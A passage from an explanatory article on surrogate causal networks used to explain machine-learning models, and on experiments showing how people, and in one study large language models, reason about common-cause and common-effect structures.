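| LINDA-BN | Learns a local Bayesian network | −0.07 to 0.13 |
| LIME | Fits a linear model to altered copies of the input | 0.20 to 0.86 |
| SHAP | Divides the prediction among the features by a rule from game theory | 0.11 to 1.00 |

LINDA-BN's rankings were thus almost unrelated to the true ones. Velmurugan and colleagues attribute this to the small range of its copies. If small changes don't alter the prediction, all features appear equally unimportant and tie in the ranking. On data about mushrooms, LINDA-BN's top features included nearly all the important ones, but on average no more than 5% of its top features were important. All the mushroom features are categories coded as yes or no, so a copy with a value of 0.93 describes a mushroom that cannot exist.

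Velmurugan and colleagues treat a network in which no feature matters as a reason for strong confidence in the prediction, the opposite of rule 2. They also stress that LINDA-BN was not meant to rank features, and recommend using its network to explore relationships between variables. That defence is fair, but those relationships come from 300 artificial copies whose features are independent by design. Any link between two features therefore reflects chance, the structure search or their joint influence on the prediction, not how they are related in patients.

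### Newer surrogate graphs

Researchers have since applied surrogate graphs to other kinds of model, and several recent papers state more explicitly what these graphs represent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) defines an explanation as a simpler model that answers a chosen set of causal questions about a system. By this definition, the common-cause network in the one-cell example does not causally explain what happens when someone changes a feature, however well it scores.

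*Causal-INSIGHT* (2026) probes trained models that predict several variables over time. It alters a model's inputs, combines the responses across variables and time steps, and builds a graph of which variables influence which predictions and after what delay. Because it alters inputs that have a time order, it doesn't have to infer the direction of an arrow from a score.

*CausalXRL* (2026) explains agents that have learned to play simple games, such as landing a spacecraft. It describes its graphs as surrogates for the agent's behaviour, not for its internal reasoning or neural computations. The data come from 200 recorded rounds of play instead of random perturbations. In these records, the spacecraft's height and speed vary together, so height may predict the agent's next action even if only speed affects it. An analyst can test whether height affects the action by changing the height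 alone and running the agent again.

*LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) learns a graph that connects concepts with a large language model's answer. No true graph is available for comparison, so the paper tests how well the answer's parents in the learned graph predict it. In three settings, the parents predicted the answer with accuracies of 0.67, 0.84 and 0.83, compared with averages of 0.59, 0.78 and 0.78 for sets of concepts that left out at least one parent.

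This test supports the choice of concepts more than the direction of the arrows, because a variable's children can predict it as well as its parents can. In the clinic, infection status and the presence of a cough each predict the other with 80% accuracy. Changing a concept in the input and checking whether the answer changes would be a more direct test of an effect.

### An effect on the prediction or on the disease

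Even a correct surrogate network describes the model, not the disease. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) distinguishes the prediction from the attribute that the model predicts. A reader may easily confuse the two if a network has a single variable called "diabetes".

Suppose the clinic's black box predicts infection from cough and fever and gives the same answers as the naive Bayes classifier described earlier. The full causal graph contains both the infection and the prediction:

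- Infection → Cough
- Infection → Fever
- Cough → Prediction
- Fever → Prediction

An infected patient may have both a cough and a fever. The infection is a common cause of these symptoms, and the prediction is their common effect. A surrogate network covers only the links from the symptoms to the prediction.

| Change | Predicted probability of infection | Actual infection |
|---|---|---|
| Someone deletes the cough from the patient's record | Falls from 0.94 to 0.50 | Unchanged |
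| A medicine stops the cough, and the clinic updates the record | Falls from 0.94 to 0.50 | Unchanged |
| A drug cures the infection, and both symptoms disappear | Falls from 0.94 to 0.06 | Cured |

The cough has a large effect on the prediction but none on the infection. An analyst can measure the effect on the prediction by changing only that input and running the model again. Querying the model can't reveal the effect on the infection, because the model's answers are the same whether coughs cause infections or infections cause coughs. Finding out which is true takes medical knowledge or an experiment on patients. People confuse the two effects in practice. In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) found that explanations of a model's predictions changed what people believed about causes in the world.

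*Global Explanations for Multivariate Time Series Forecasting Models via K-Order Markov Approximations* (2026) makes the same distinction with two graphs, one for what the model has learned and one for the process that generated the data. If the model relies on a spurious correlation, the first graph should include it, because the correlation affects the predictions. The paper proposes auditing the model by comparing the graphs, and treats any difference as a sign of what the model got wrong.

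That goes too far as a general rule. The clinic's model rightly uses coughs to predict infection, even though coughs don't cause it. A difference between the graphs is a reason for caution when using the model to choose treatments or applying it where the correlations may change. It doesn't show that the model predicts poorly for the patients it was built for.

Some questions involve both graphs. *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* (Karimi, 2026) distinguishes questions about the world, such as why most successful loan applicants are male, questions about how the model works, and questions about a single decision, such as how a rejected applicant could get a loan. The answer for the rejected applicant depends on both how the model responds to its inputs and what else would change if the applicant acted on the advice.

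In *Machine Learning Explanations by Surrogate Causal Models (MaLESCaMo)* (2023), Termine, Antonucci and Facchini outlined a project to answer such questions. In their example, a bank's black box rejects a loan application from Peter, a factory worker on a low wage. An ordinary explanation might recommend a higher salary, but Peter would probably have to change jobs to get one, and that could also affect the decision. Their procedure starts like LINDA-BN, with altered copies of Peter's record and the black box's output for each. It then learns a partial ancestral graph, which allows for hidden common causes, and an expert chooses one causal graph from those that remain possible. Where the data don't determine an answer, the procedure can give a range.

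The expert has to supply more than the directions of the last few edges. If the program alters job and salary independently, they are independent in the copies, even if one strongly affects the other in real life. The procedure also keeps only copies within a certain distance of the original record, and that distance is a common effect of all the changes. If a copy may differ from Peter's record in only one feature, a change of job rules out a change of salary. The learned graph could then link job and salary because of how the program selected the copies. The expert would still have to supply the knowledge that a new job would change Peter's pay.

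## How people read and reason about the two shapes

People can make two kinds of error with a causal diagram. They may mistake an arrow or a correlation for a causal effect, or they may know what causes what and still draw the wrong conclusions. Most experiments test only for the second kind of error, because the experimenters tell participants what causes what and then ask for probabilities. Such experiments can't show how people would interpret a network that a program had learned from data.

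### Reasoning from a known structure

Rehder (2025), in *A Magic Act in Causal Reasoning*, describes a typical experiment on the common cause. Students read that low interest rates cause both small trade deficits and high retirement savings. They then rate, from 0 to 100, the probability that an economy with low interest rates and normal retirement savings has a small trade deficit. The savings should make no difference, because the students already know the interest rate. But they give higher ratings when savings are high than when savings are normal.

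Psychologists call it a Markov violation when people treat variables as dependent even though the causal Markov condition makes them independent. More than a dozen studies have found such violations. They also occur with chains, where people who know the middle variable's value still use the first variable to predict the last.

People make related mistakes with a common effect. If they don't know whether the effect occurred, they treat its causes as positively correlated, although the causes are independent. If they know that it occurred, they explain away, but not enough.

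*Failures of explaining away and screening off in described versus experienced causal learning scenarios* (Rehder and Waldmann, 2017) compared people who read a description of the causal relations with people who saw sample data containing the correlations those relations imply. One group of 48 students at New York University read only a description of two independent causes of one effect, in a story about the economy, the weather or society, and answered 11 kinds of question about it. *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026) reanalysed the students' answers. When the effect had occurred, the students rated one cause only about 10 points less likely if the other cause was present than if it was absent.

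The stories included no probabilities, so there is no single correct figure to compare this with. In the car example, the probability of a flat battery differs by 44 percentage points between a full tank and an empty one.

Rehder and Waldmann attribute both errors to an associative bias that they call the rich-get-richer principle. The more variables in a network are present, the more likely people think the rest are, whichever way the arrows point. When people know that a patient has an infection, they think a fever is more likely if the patient also has a cough, although the cough should make no difference. When a car won't start, finding that the tank is empty should make a flat battery less likely, but the bias makes people lower their estimate too little.

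The errors were larger among people who read descriptions than among people who saw data. Rehder and Waldmann call this counterintuitive because the descriptions drew attention to the causal structure. Rottman and Hastie (2015) had already asked whether experience removes the errors in *Do Markov Violations and Failures of Explaining Away Persist with Experience?* Ambuehl and colleagues consider the evidence mixed and cite a later paper by Rottman and Hastie.

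People do use causal structure. In the research that Ambuehl and colleagues review, their judgments usually move in the right direction, but too little. In one experiment, participants read an essay supporting Fidel Castro and learned that its author had either chosen a side freely or received one at random. When they then learned that the side was random, they became much less confident that the author favoured Castro.

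People also do better when the relationships are clear-cut. In an experiment where the variables determined one another exactly, participants relied almost entirely on the variable that screened off the other. In another, about two thirds of participants consistently picked the right causal model when this required seeing that the middle variable in a chain blocks the first variable's influence on the last. Those participants had plenty of data and chose between ready-made models, so they didn't have to estimate a probability from a story.

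### Causes that people add to the story

Some apparent errors may come from people using knowledge that the diagram leaves out. Ambuehl and colleagues give the example Fitness ← Jogging → Weight loss. If these were the only three variables, then among joggers, weight loss would give no information about fitness. But people know that some joggers also cycle, which affects both. Someone who takes cycling into account will correctly expect fitness and weight loss to be correlated even among joggers, although the diagram implies they are not.

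Juhwa Park and Steven Sloman tested this idea by changing how a common cause produced its effects. In one version of an example, living in Africa leads people to wear sunglasses and long sleeves because of the strong sunlight. In the other version, they wear the long sleeves to protect against malaria. The table below gives average ratings over several such examples.

| How the cause produces its two effects | Rating of one effect, given the cause | Rating after learning that the other effect is absent | Fall |
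|---|---|---|---|
| Through the same mechanism | 75.8 | 66.5 | 9.3 |
| Through different mechanisms | 75.1 | 72.0 | 3.1 |

The fall is reasonable when the two effects share a mechanism. Someone who lives in Africa but doesn't wear sunglasses may live somewhere cloudy, where long sleeves are less needed for sun protection. Knowing that someone lives in Africa doesn't tell us how much sun they get, just as knowing that a patient is infected doesn't tell us how severe the infection is. The smaller fall when the mechanisms differ is harder to justify this way.

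Unmentioned causes can also make weak explaining away reasonable. If the background rate in the car example were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the probability of a flat battery in a car that won't start would be 31% with a full tank and 21% with an empty one. The correct difference would then be 10 points, about the same as the difference in the students' ratings.

A high background rate can't be the whole explanation. It leaves the causes independent when the effect is unknown, but people treat them as correlated even then. Rehder also allowed for background rates by fitting them, along with the strengths of the causes, to each person's ratings under the correct model. People still explained away much less than their fitted models implied.

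People may also assume that the causes interact. Cruz and colleagues asked 50 people about an invented disease, Ling fever, that three types of mosquito can spread. Participants were not told whether bites from different types strengthen each other's effect. If so, learning about one type of bite should reduce the probability of another by less than under the noisy-OR rule. Based on the answers, people seem to explain away less often when they assume such an interaction.

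Another possible reason, according to Cruz and colleagues, is that people sometimes consider the correct change too small to be worth reporting. Participants also struggled when they had evidence that the fever was absent and then learned something that counted against this evidence. Cruz and colleagues compare this to the difficulty of understanding a double negative.

### A sampling account of the errors

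Davis and Rehder proposed a model called the mutation sampler, which produces the same errors without assuming that people misunderstand the causal structure. It assumes that people imagine a few possible cases and count them:

1. Imagine a case that obviously fits the causal story, such as a patient with an infection, a cough and a fever, or a patient with none of them.
2. Consider changing one variable. Always accept the change if the new case is more probable than the current one. Otherwise, accept it with a probability equal to the ratio of the two.
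3. Repeat this several times, and estimate probabilities from how often each kind of case came up.

With thousands of repetitions, the starting case hardly matters and the estimates are correct. With about a dozen repetitions, cases where everything is present or everything is absent come up too often. The table below shows the procedure's results for the infection and car examples, pooled over many runs of 12 cases, half starting with everything present and half with everything absent.

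| Question | Correct probability | Estimate from short runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fever, in an infected patient with a cough | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Fever, in an infected patient without a cough | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Flat battery, if the tank is empty | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| Flat battery, if the tank is full | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| Flat battery, if the car did not start and the tank is empty | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Flat battery, if the car did not start and the tank is full | 0.67 | 0.71 |

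The short runs reproduce all three errors. Cough still affects the estimate for fever in infected patients, the two faults appear correlated before anyone tries to start the car, and explaining away is too weak, with a difference of 0.31 instead of 0.44.

The model also predicts that if a common cause makes one effect more likely and prevents the other, people will treat the two effects as negatively correlated even when they know whether the cause is present. This is because they start from the cases that fit the story, which have either the cause and the first effect without the second, or the second effect alone. Rehder had found this negative correlation in an experiment published in 2024. When the cause prevented both effects, the mistaken correlation was positive again.

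In 2025 he looked for a structure in which the error should disappear. One variable causes two others, which both cause a fourth, as in the network where a careless owner causes a flat battery and an empty tank. The two middle variables are independent when the first is known and nothing is known about the fourth. For some participants, each of the four links made its effect more likely. For the rest, one of the two middle variables made the fourth less likely, as in "High retirement savings prevent high job mobility."

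When one of the four links is preventive, the first variable makes the last one more likely by one route and less likely by the other. No case then fits all four links, so the model has no obvious case to start from and predicts no consistent error.

In the experiment, 112 students each answered 32 questions. When no link was preventive, the state of one middle variable changed the rating of the other by an average of 9.6 points in the usual direction. In each of the two groups with a preventive link, the average differed from zero by only 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant. These groups had only about 28 students each, so the experiment could have missed a small error.

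The result supports the sampling account because Rehder derived the prediction before testing it. The model's fit to the ratings adds little support. In the groups with a preventive link, a version of the model with no preferred starting case fitted only marginally better than one that started with everything present or absent, and an ordinary Bayesian network fitted slightly better than both. An associative account might also explain the result if associations could be positive or negative. The two middle variables would then have a positive association through their common cause and a negative one through their common effect, and these could cancel out.

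The sampling account implies that the errors are a side effect of a sensible shortcut. Davis and Rehder showed that, for the same small number of imagined cases, starting from probable ones usually makes estimates more accurate overall. Ambuehl and colleagues know of no generally accepted explanation for all the patterns.

### Different stories with the same statistics

Markov equivalent structures should lead to the same predictions from the same data. In *Non-Bayesian Inference*, Bes, Sloman and colleagues (2012) tested whether people's predictions follow this rule. They gave 144 students in Toulouse statistics about three variables, such as magnesium level, sleep quality and muscle tone. All three were high in 40% of people, all three were low in another 40%, and the remaining 20% had a mix of high and low values.

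The students then read one of three scientific explanations, or none. In the common-cause version, magnesium improves both sleep and muscle tone. In the two chain versions, either sleep affects muscle tone through magnesium or muscle tone affects sleep through magnesium. The students then learned that Mary, aged 35, sleeps well, and estimated the probability that she has good muscle tone.

The causal explanation should not affect the answer. If high and low values are equally common and both links are equally strong, the probability is 81% in all three structures. But the students' estimates were highest when the known variable was a cause of the one they had to predict, somewhat lower when it was an effect, and lowest when the two variables had a common cause. Students also gave higher estimates with no explanation than with a common cause.

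Bes and colleagues suggest that people judge an event more likely when they can easily explain how the evidence leads to it. A chain from sleep through magnesium to muscle tone needs only one explanation, while a common cause needs two, one for how magnesium affects sleep and another for how it affects muscle tone.

If students had combined the statistics with prior beliefs about the strength of each link, as a Bayesian would, their estimates for the common cause should, under reasonable assumptions, have fallen between those for the two chains. Their average was below both. In a later experiment, participants saw individual cases instead of summary percentages, and a Bayesian learning model did not explain their judgments.

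The average hides large differences between people. Bes and colleagues sorted the students into three groups:

| Students | Pattern |
|---|---|
| 58 | Rated the common cause lowest and the two chains about equally |
| 57 | Rated all three structures about equally |
| 29 | Rated prediction from cause to effect highest and from effect to cause lowest |

Many people let causal direction affect their probability estimates even when it should not. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked whether it is more likely that a blue-eyed mother has a blue-eyed daughter or that a blue-eyed girl has a blue-eyed mother. If blue eyes are equally common in both generations, the two probabilities are equal, but most people thought the first was more likely.

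These results suggest that a reader who mistakes a common cause for a chain may wrongly expect an intervention on one variable to change the other, and may also overestimate how well one predicts the other.

### Observing an action and choosing one

The direction of a causal link should matter when someone intervenes. Ambuehl and colleagues describe an experiment in which York Hagmayer and Steven Sloman tested this by arranging the same three variables as a chain and as a common cause. In the chain, an action affected a middle variable, which affected an outcome. In the common-cause version, the middle variable affected both the action and the outcome.

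When participants only observed that someone had taken the action, they judged the middle variable equally likely in both structures. When the person had deliberately chosen the action or been forced to take it, participants judged the middle variable more likely in the chain. This matches the truncated factorisation, because an action set from outside gives no evidence about its usual causes.

People who know that two variables share a cause can understand that changing one will not change the other, even if they estimate the probabilities inaccurately. The greater danger is that nobody tells them the causal structure or they infer the wrong one from a diagram.

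### Taking arrows for causes

The LINDA-BN paper warns against reading a common-cause structure causally, but it tests the method on datasets, not readers. Babakov, Reiter and Bugarín (2025) came closer to studying this misreading in *Explaining Bayesian Networks Reasoning to the General Public*. They recruited 124 people, most with little experience of Bayesian networks, and gave them a short introduction that described the networks as models of how causes affect probabilities.

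The participants then took a five-question quiz. One question showed a network with arrows from smoking to lung cancer and from lung cancer to dyspnoea, and asked which of three causal statements was true. Most participants (84.3%) correctly chose the statement that smoking "directly causes" lung cancer. Ten people chose the statement that dyspnoea causes cancer, and seven chose the statement that cancer causes smoking. A similar share, 85.1%, knew that an abnormal X-ray could change the probabilities of other variables even against the direction of the arrows.

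The quiz shows that most people can follow the direction of an arrow after brief training. It doesn't show that they would read arrows causally on their own, because the introduction had taught them to do so and every option was causal, with none saying that the arrow represents only a dependence.

The causal answer was right here, since smoking does cause lung cancer. But Babakov and colleagues note that arrows in many networks learned from data indicate conditional dependence, not definite causes. Someone who learned from the quiz to read arrows as causes could easily misread such a network.

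The training covered reasoning from causes to effects and from effects to causes, but not from one cause of a common effect to another. Babakov and colleagues left out this last kind because they thought it might be too difficult for the general public and was arguably less important, but the main task included it.

In one of the two scenarios in the main task, a car had anti-lock brakes but no airbags, and the driver's medical treatment cost about $10,000. These facts raised the probability of severe damage to the car from 12.8% to 55.3%. The medical costs and the damage are both effects of the accident, so high costs are evidence of damage but don't cause it. After reading an explanation of how the evidence affected the prediction, most of the 88 participants whose answers the researchers kept said the explanation was clear and increased their trust.

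Babakov and colleagues asked about clarity and trust. They could also have tested for the causal misreading by asking whether cheaper medical treatment would have reduced the damage. Few people would have said yes, because they know how accidents work. With unfamiliar variables, they would have to rely more on the diagram.

Ambuehl and colleagues describe a theoretical example, due to Ran Spiegler, of what happens when someone mistakes a common effect for a chain. A dietary supplement and a disease both affect a symptom, because the supplement hides it:

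Supplement → Symptom ← Disease

But a consumer believes that the symptom causes the disease:

Supplement → Symptom → Disease

While the consumer doesn't take the supplement, the symptom and the disease are strongly correlated, so it seems that hiding the symptom would prevent the disease, and they start taking the supplement. If they take it all the time, the symptom never appears and the correlation vanishes, so the supplement seems useless and they cut back. If the supplement is cheap enough, they end up taking it some of the time, even though it has no effect on the disease.

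### Explanations that change beliefs about the world

A reader may also form causal beliefs without seeing a diagram. Tešić and Hahn studied counterfactual explanations, which describe how an input would have to change for a model to give a different prediction. In their first experiment, 93 participants advised a friend called Tom on how to increase his salary.

A control group heard only that various factors are related to salary. A second group also heard that an AI system had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third group received this prediction and an explanation for each factor. One explanation was that the system would have predicted a salary of £30,000 or more if Tom had owned an office plant.

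The nine factors included plausible causes of a high salary (such as an advanced degree), likely effects (such as renting a penthouse), and apparently irrelevant things (such as the office plant). Participants rated how well each factor predicted salary and whether they would recommend that Tom change it to earn more.

Participants who saw the explanations were more willing to recommend changes than either of the other groups. Compared with seeing the prediction alone, the explanations did not significantly affect how well participants thought the factors predicted salary. They seem to have changed beliefs about what causes a higher salary, not just about what is associated with one. The effect on recommendations was small overall and not significant for education and job sector, which participants already considered worth changing.

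Tešić and Hahn repeated the experiment with 271 people and gave half of them a warning. The version for people who saw explanations included the sentence "AI systems learn correlations in data." It also said that correlated factors need not cause a higher salary and that the explanations, too, were about correlations. The warning appeared on a separate page and again before the questions.

Without the warning, the explanations again made people more willing to recommend changes. This time, the prediction alone also had some effect compared with the control group. With the warning, people who saw explanations were about as willing to recommend changes as those who saw only the prediction. The warning did not significantly change how well people thought the factors predicted salary, so it seems to have corrected the causal belief without making people distrust the correlation.

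The result is encouraging for anyone presenting a learned network, but it may not apply directly. The participants read sentences rather than diagrams, and the warning appeared repeatedly in a short session. They also knew something about salaries, and Tešić and Hahn expect explanations to affect beliefs about less familiar subjects at least as much.

### Interfaces that explain a network

In *Comparing verbal, visual and combined explanations for Bayesian Network inferences*, Nyberg, Mascaro and colleagues (2025) tested whether a better interface could help people reason with a network. They randomly assigned 124 participants to four versions of an interface. One showed only the standard network diagram with its probabilities and a scale for describing changes. The other three added explanations in words, explanations through colour and animation, or both.

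One of their two test networks concerns an invented skin disease, Dermascare:

- Podunk Beach → Sunscreen
- Podunk Beach → Ice cream
- Podunk Beach → Dermascare
- Sunscreen → Dermascare
- Dermascare → Bruising
- Dermascare → Peeling
- Mutation → Peeling

This network contains both shapes. Visiting the beach is a common cause of eating ice cream and getting the disease, while peeling skin is a common effect of the disease and a genetic mutation.

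In one version of the network, learning that someone used the sunscreen raises the probability of Dermascare by 28 percentage points. The interface splits this increase into two parts. Sunscreen use is evidence of a visit to the beach, which adds 32 points, but the direct connection from sunscreen to the disease subtracts 4. A reader who saw only the total might conclude that the sunscreen causes the disease, although in a causal reading the sunscreen slightly protects against it.

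Nyberg and colleagues compared the interfaces using odds ratios. An odds ratio of 2 means the odds of a correct answer were twice as high as with the standard interface.

| What the question asked about | Words | Colour and animation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contribution of one observation | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| How two causes of a common effect interact | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
| How much each path contributes | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |

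All of these improvements were statistically significant. Combining words and visuals gave the highest odds ratio for every type of question, but for common-effect questions the advantage over either alone could be due to chance.

One common-effect question asked how much peeling skin would raise the probability of Dermascare if nobody knew about the mutation. These questions were easier than they sound, because participants given the added explanations could find the answer on the screen, as a phrase such as "greatly increases" or as a colour. The result shows that explanations of this kind communicate explaining away well, but not that people learn to work it out for themselves.

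None of the interfaces significantly improved answers to questions that required a further inference. One such question was how the probability of Dermascare would change if participants also learned that someone had eaten ice cream. It would increase, because eating ice cream is evidence of a visit to the beach. This is a common-cause inference, since ice cream has no effect on the disease in the network.

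The experiment included only three questions of this type, so it could have missed a modest improvement. The participants also received little training, and Nyberg and colleagues had disabled the usual functions for adding observations and viewing probability tables. An interface that let people add the ice cream observation themselves might have helped more.

None of the example questions asked about interventions. A participant could have answered every question about paths correctly without considering whether banning the sunscreen would prevent the disease. The split into paths provides the right information for that question only if the arrows are causal and the network includes every important common cause. If the network left out the beach, the interface would attribute all 28 points to the sunscreen.

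### Language models on common-effect problems

In February 2026, Dettki and colleagues compared more than 20 large language models with the 48 students from Rehder and Waldmann's experiment. They gave the models the same stories and the same 11 kinds of question about two independent causes of one effect, and asked them either to answer immediately or to reason step by step first. They also tried replacing the variable names with random strings and adding irrelevant text.

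Like the students, the models rated the effect as more likely when more of its causes were present. But most models explained away much more strongly than the students did. Most also treated the causes as independent when they had no information about the effect, while the students treated them as correlated. A minority of models made the same error as the students.

Irrelevant text weakened explaining away in many models and made them more likely to treat the causes as correlated, though still less so than the students. Step-by-step reasoning largely restored explaining away. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same pattern of answers in every condition, while smaller and older models varied more. Newer models have replaced those in the study, so the results may not describe current ones.

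Stronger explaining away isn't necessarily more accurate. Dettki and colleagues fitted a noisy-OR network to each model's answers and found that most models answered as if the stated causes were nearly sufficient for the effect and other causes rarely produced it. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the fitted strengths were close to 1 and the background rate was close to 0.

With those values in the car example, a car that won't start and has a full tank must have a flat battery. If the tank is empty, the probability of a flat battery returns to 20%. The difference is 80 points, compared with the correct 44. An adviser who reasoned this way would be too confident about the battery, because a broken starter motor could also keep the car from starting.

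The students seem to have allowed more than the models did for causes that the story didn't mention. Dettki and colleagues point out that the instructions didn't say whether to consider such causes, which could explain part of the difference between students and models. This omission doesn't explain why the students treated independent causes as correlated.

The comparison covers only the common-effect structure, so it doesn't show whether language models let one effect of a known common cause influence their estimate of another. The students didn't see the versions with random names or irrelevant text, so we don't know whether those changes would have affected people as much as they affected the models. And because every prompt stated the causal relations, the experiment didn't test whether a model would mistake a correlation for a cause.
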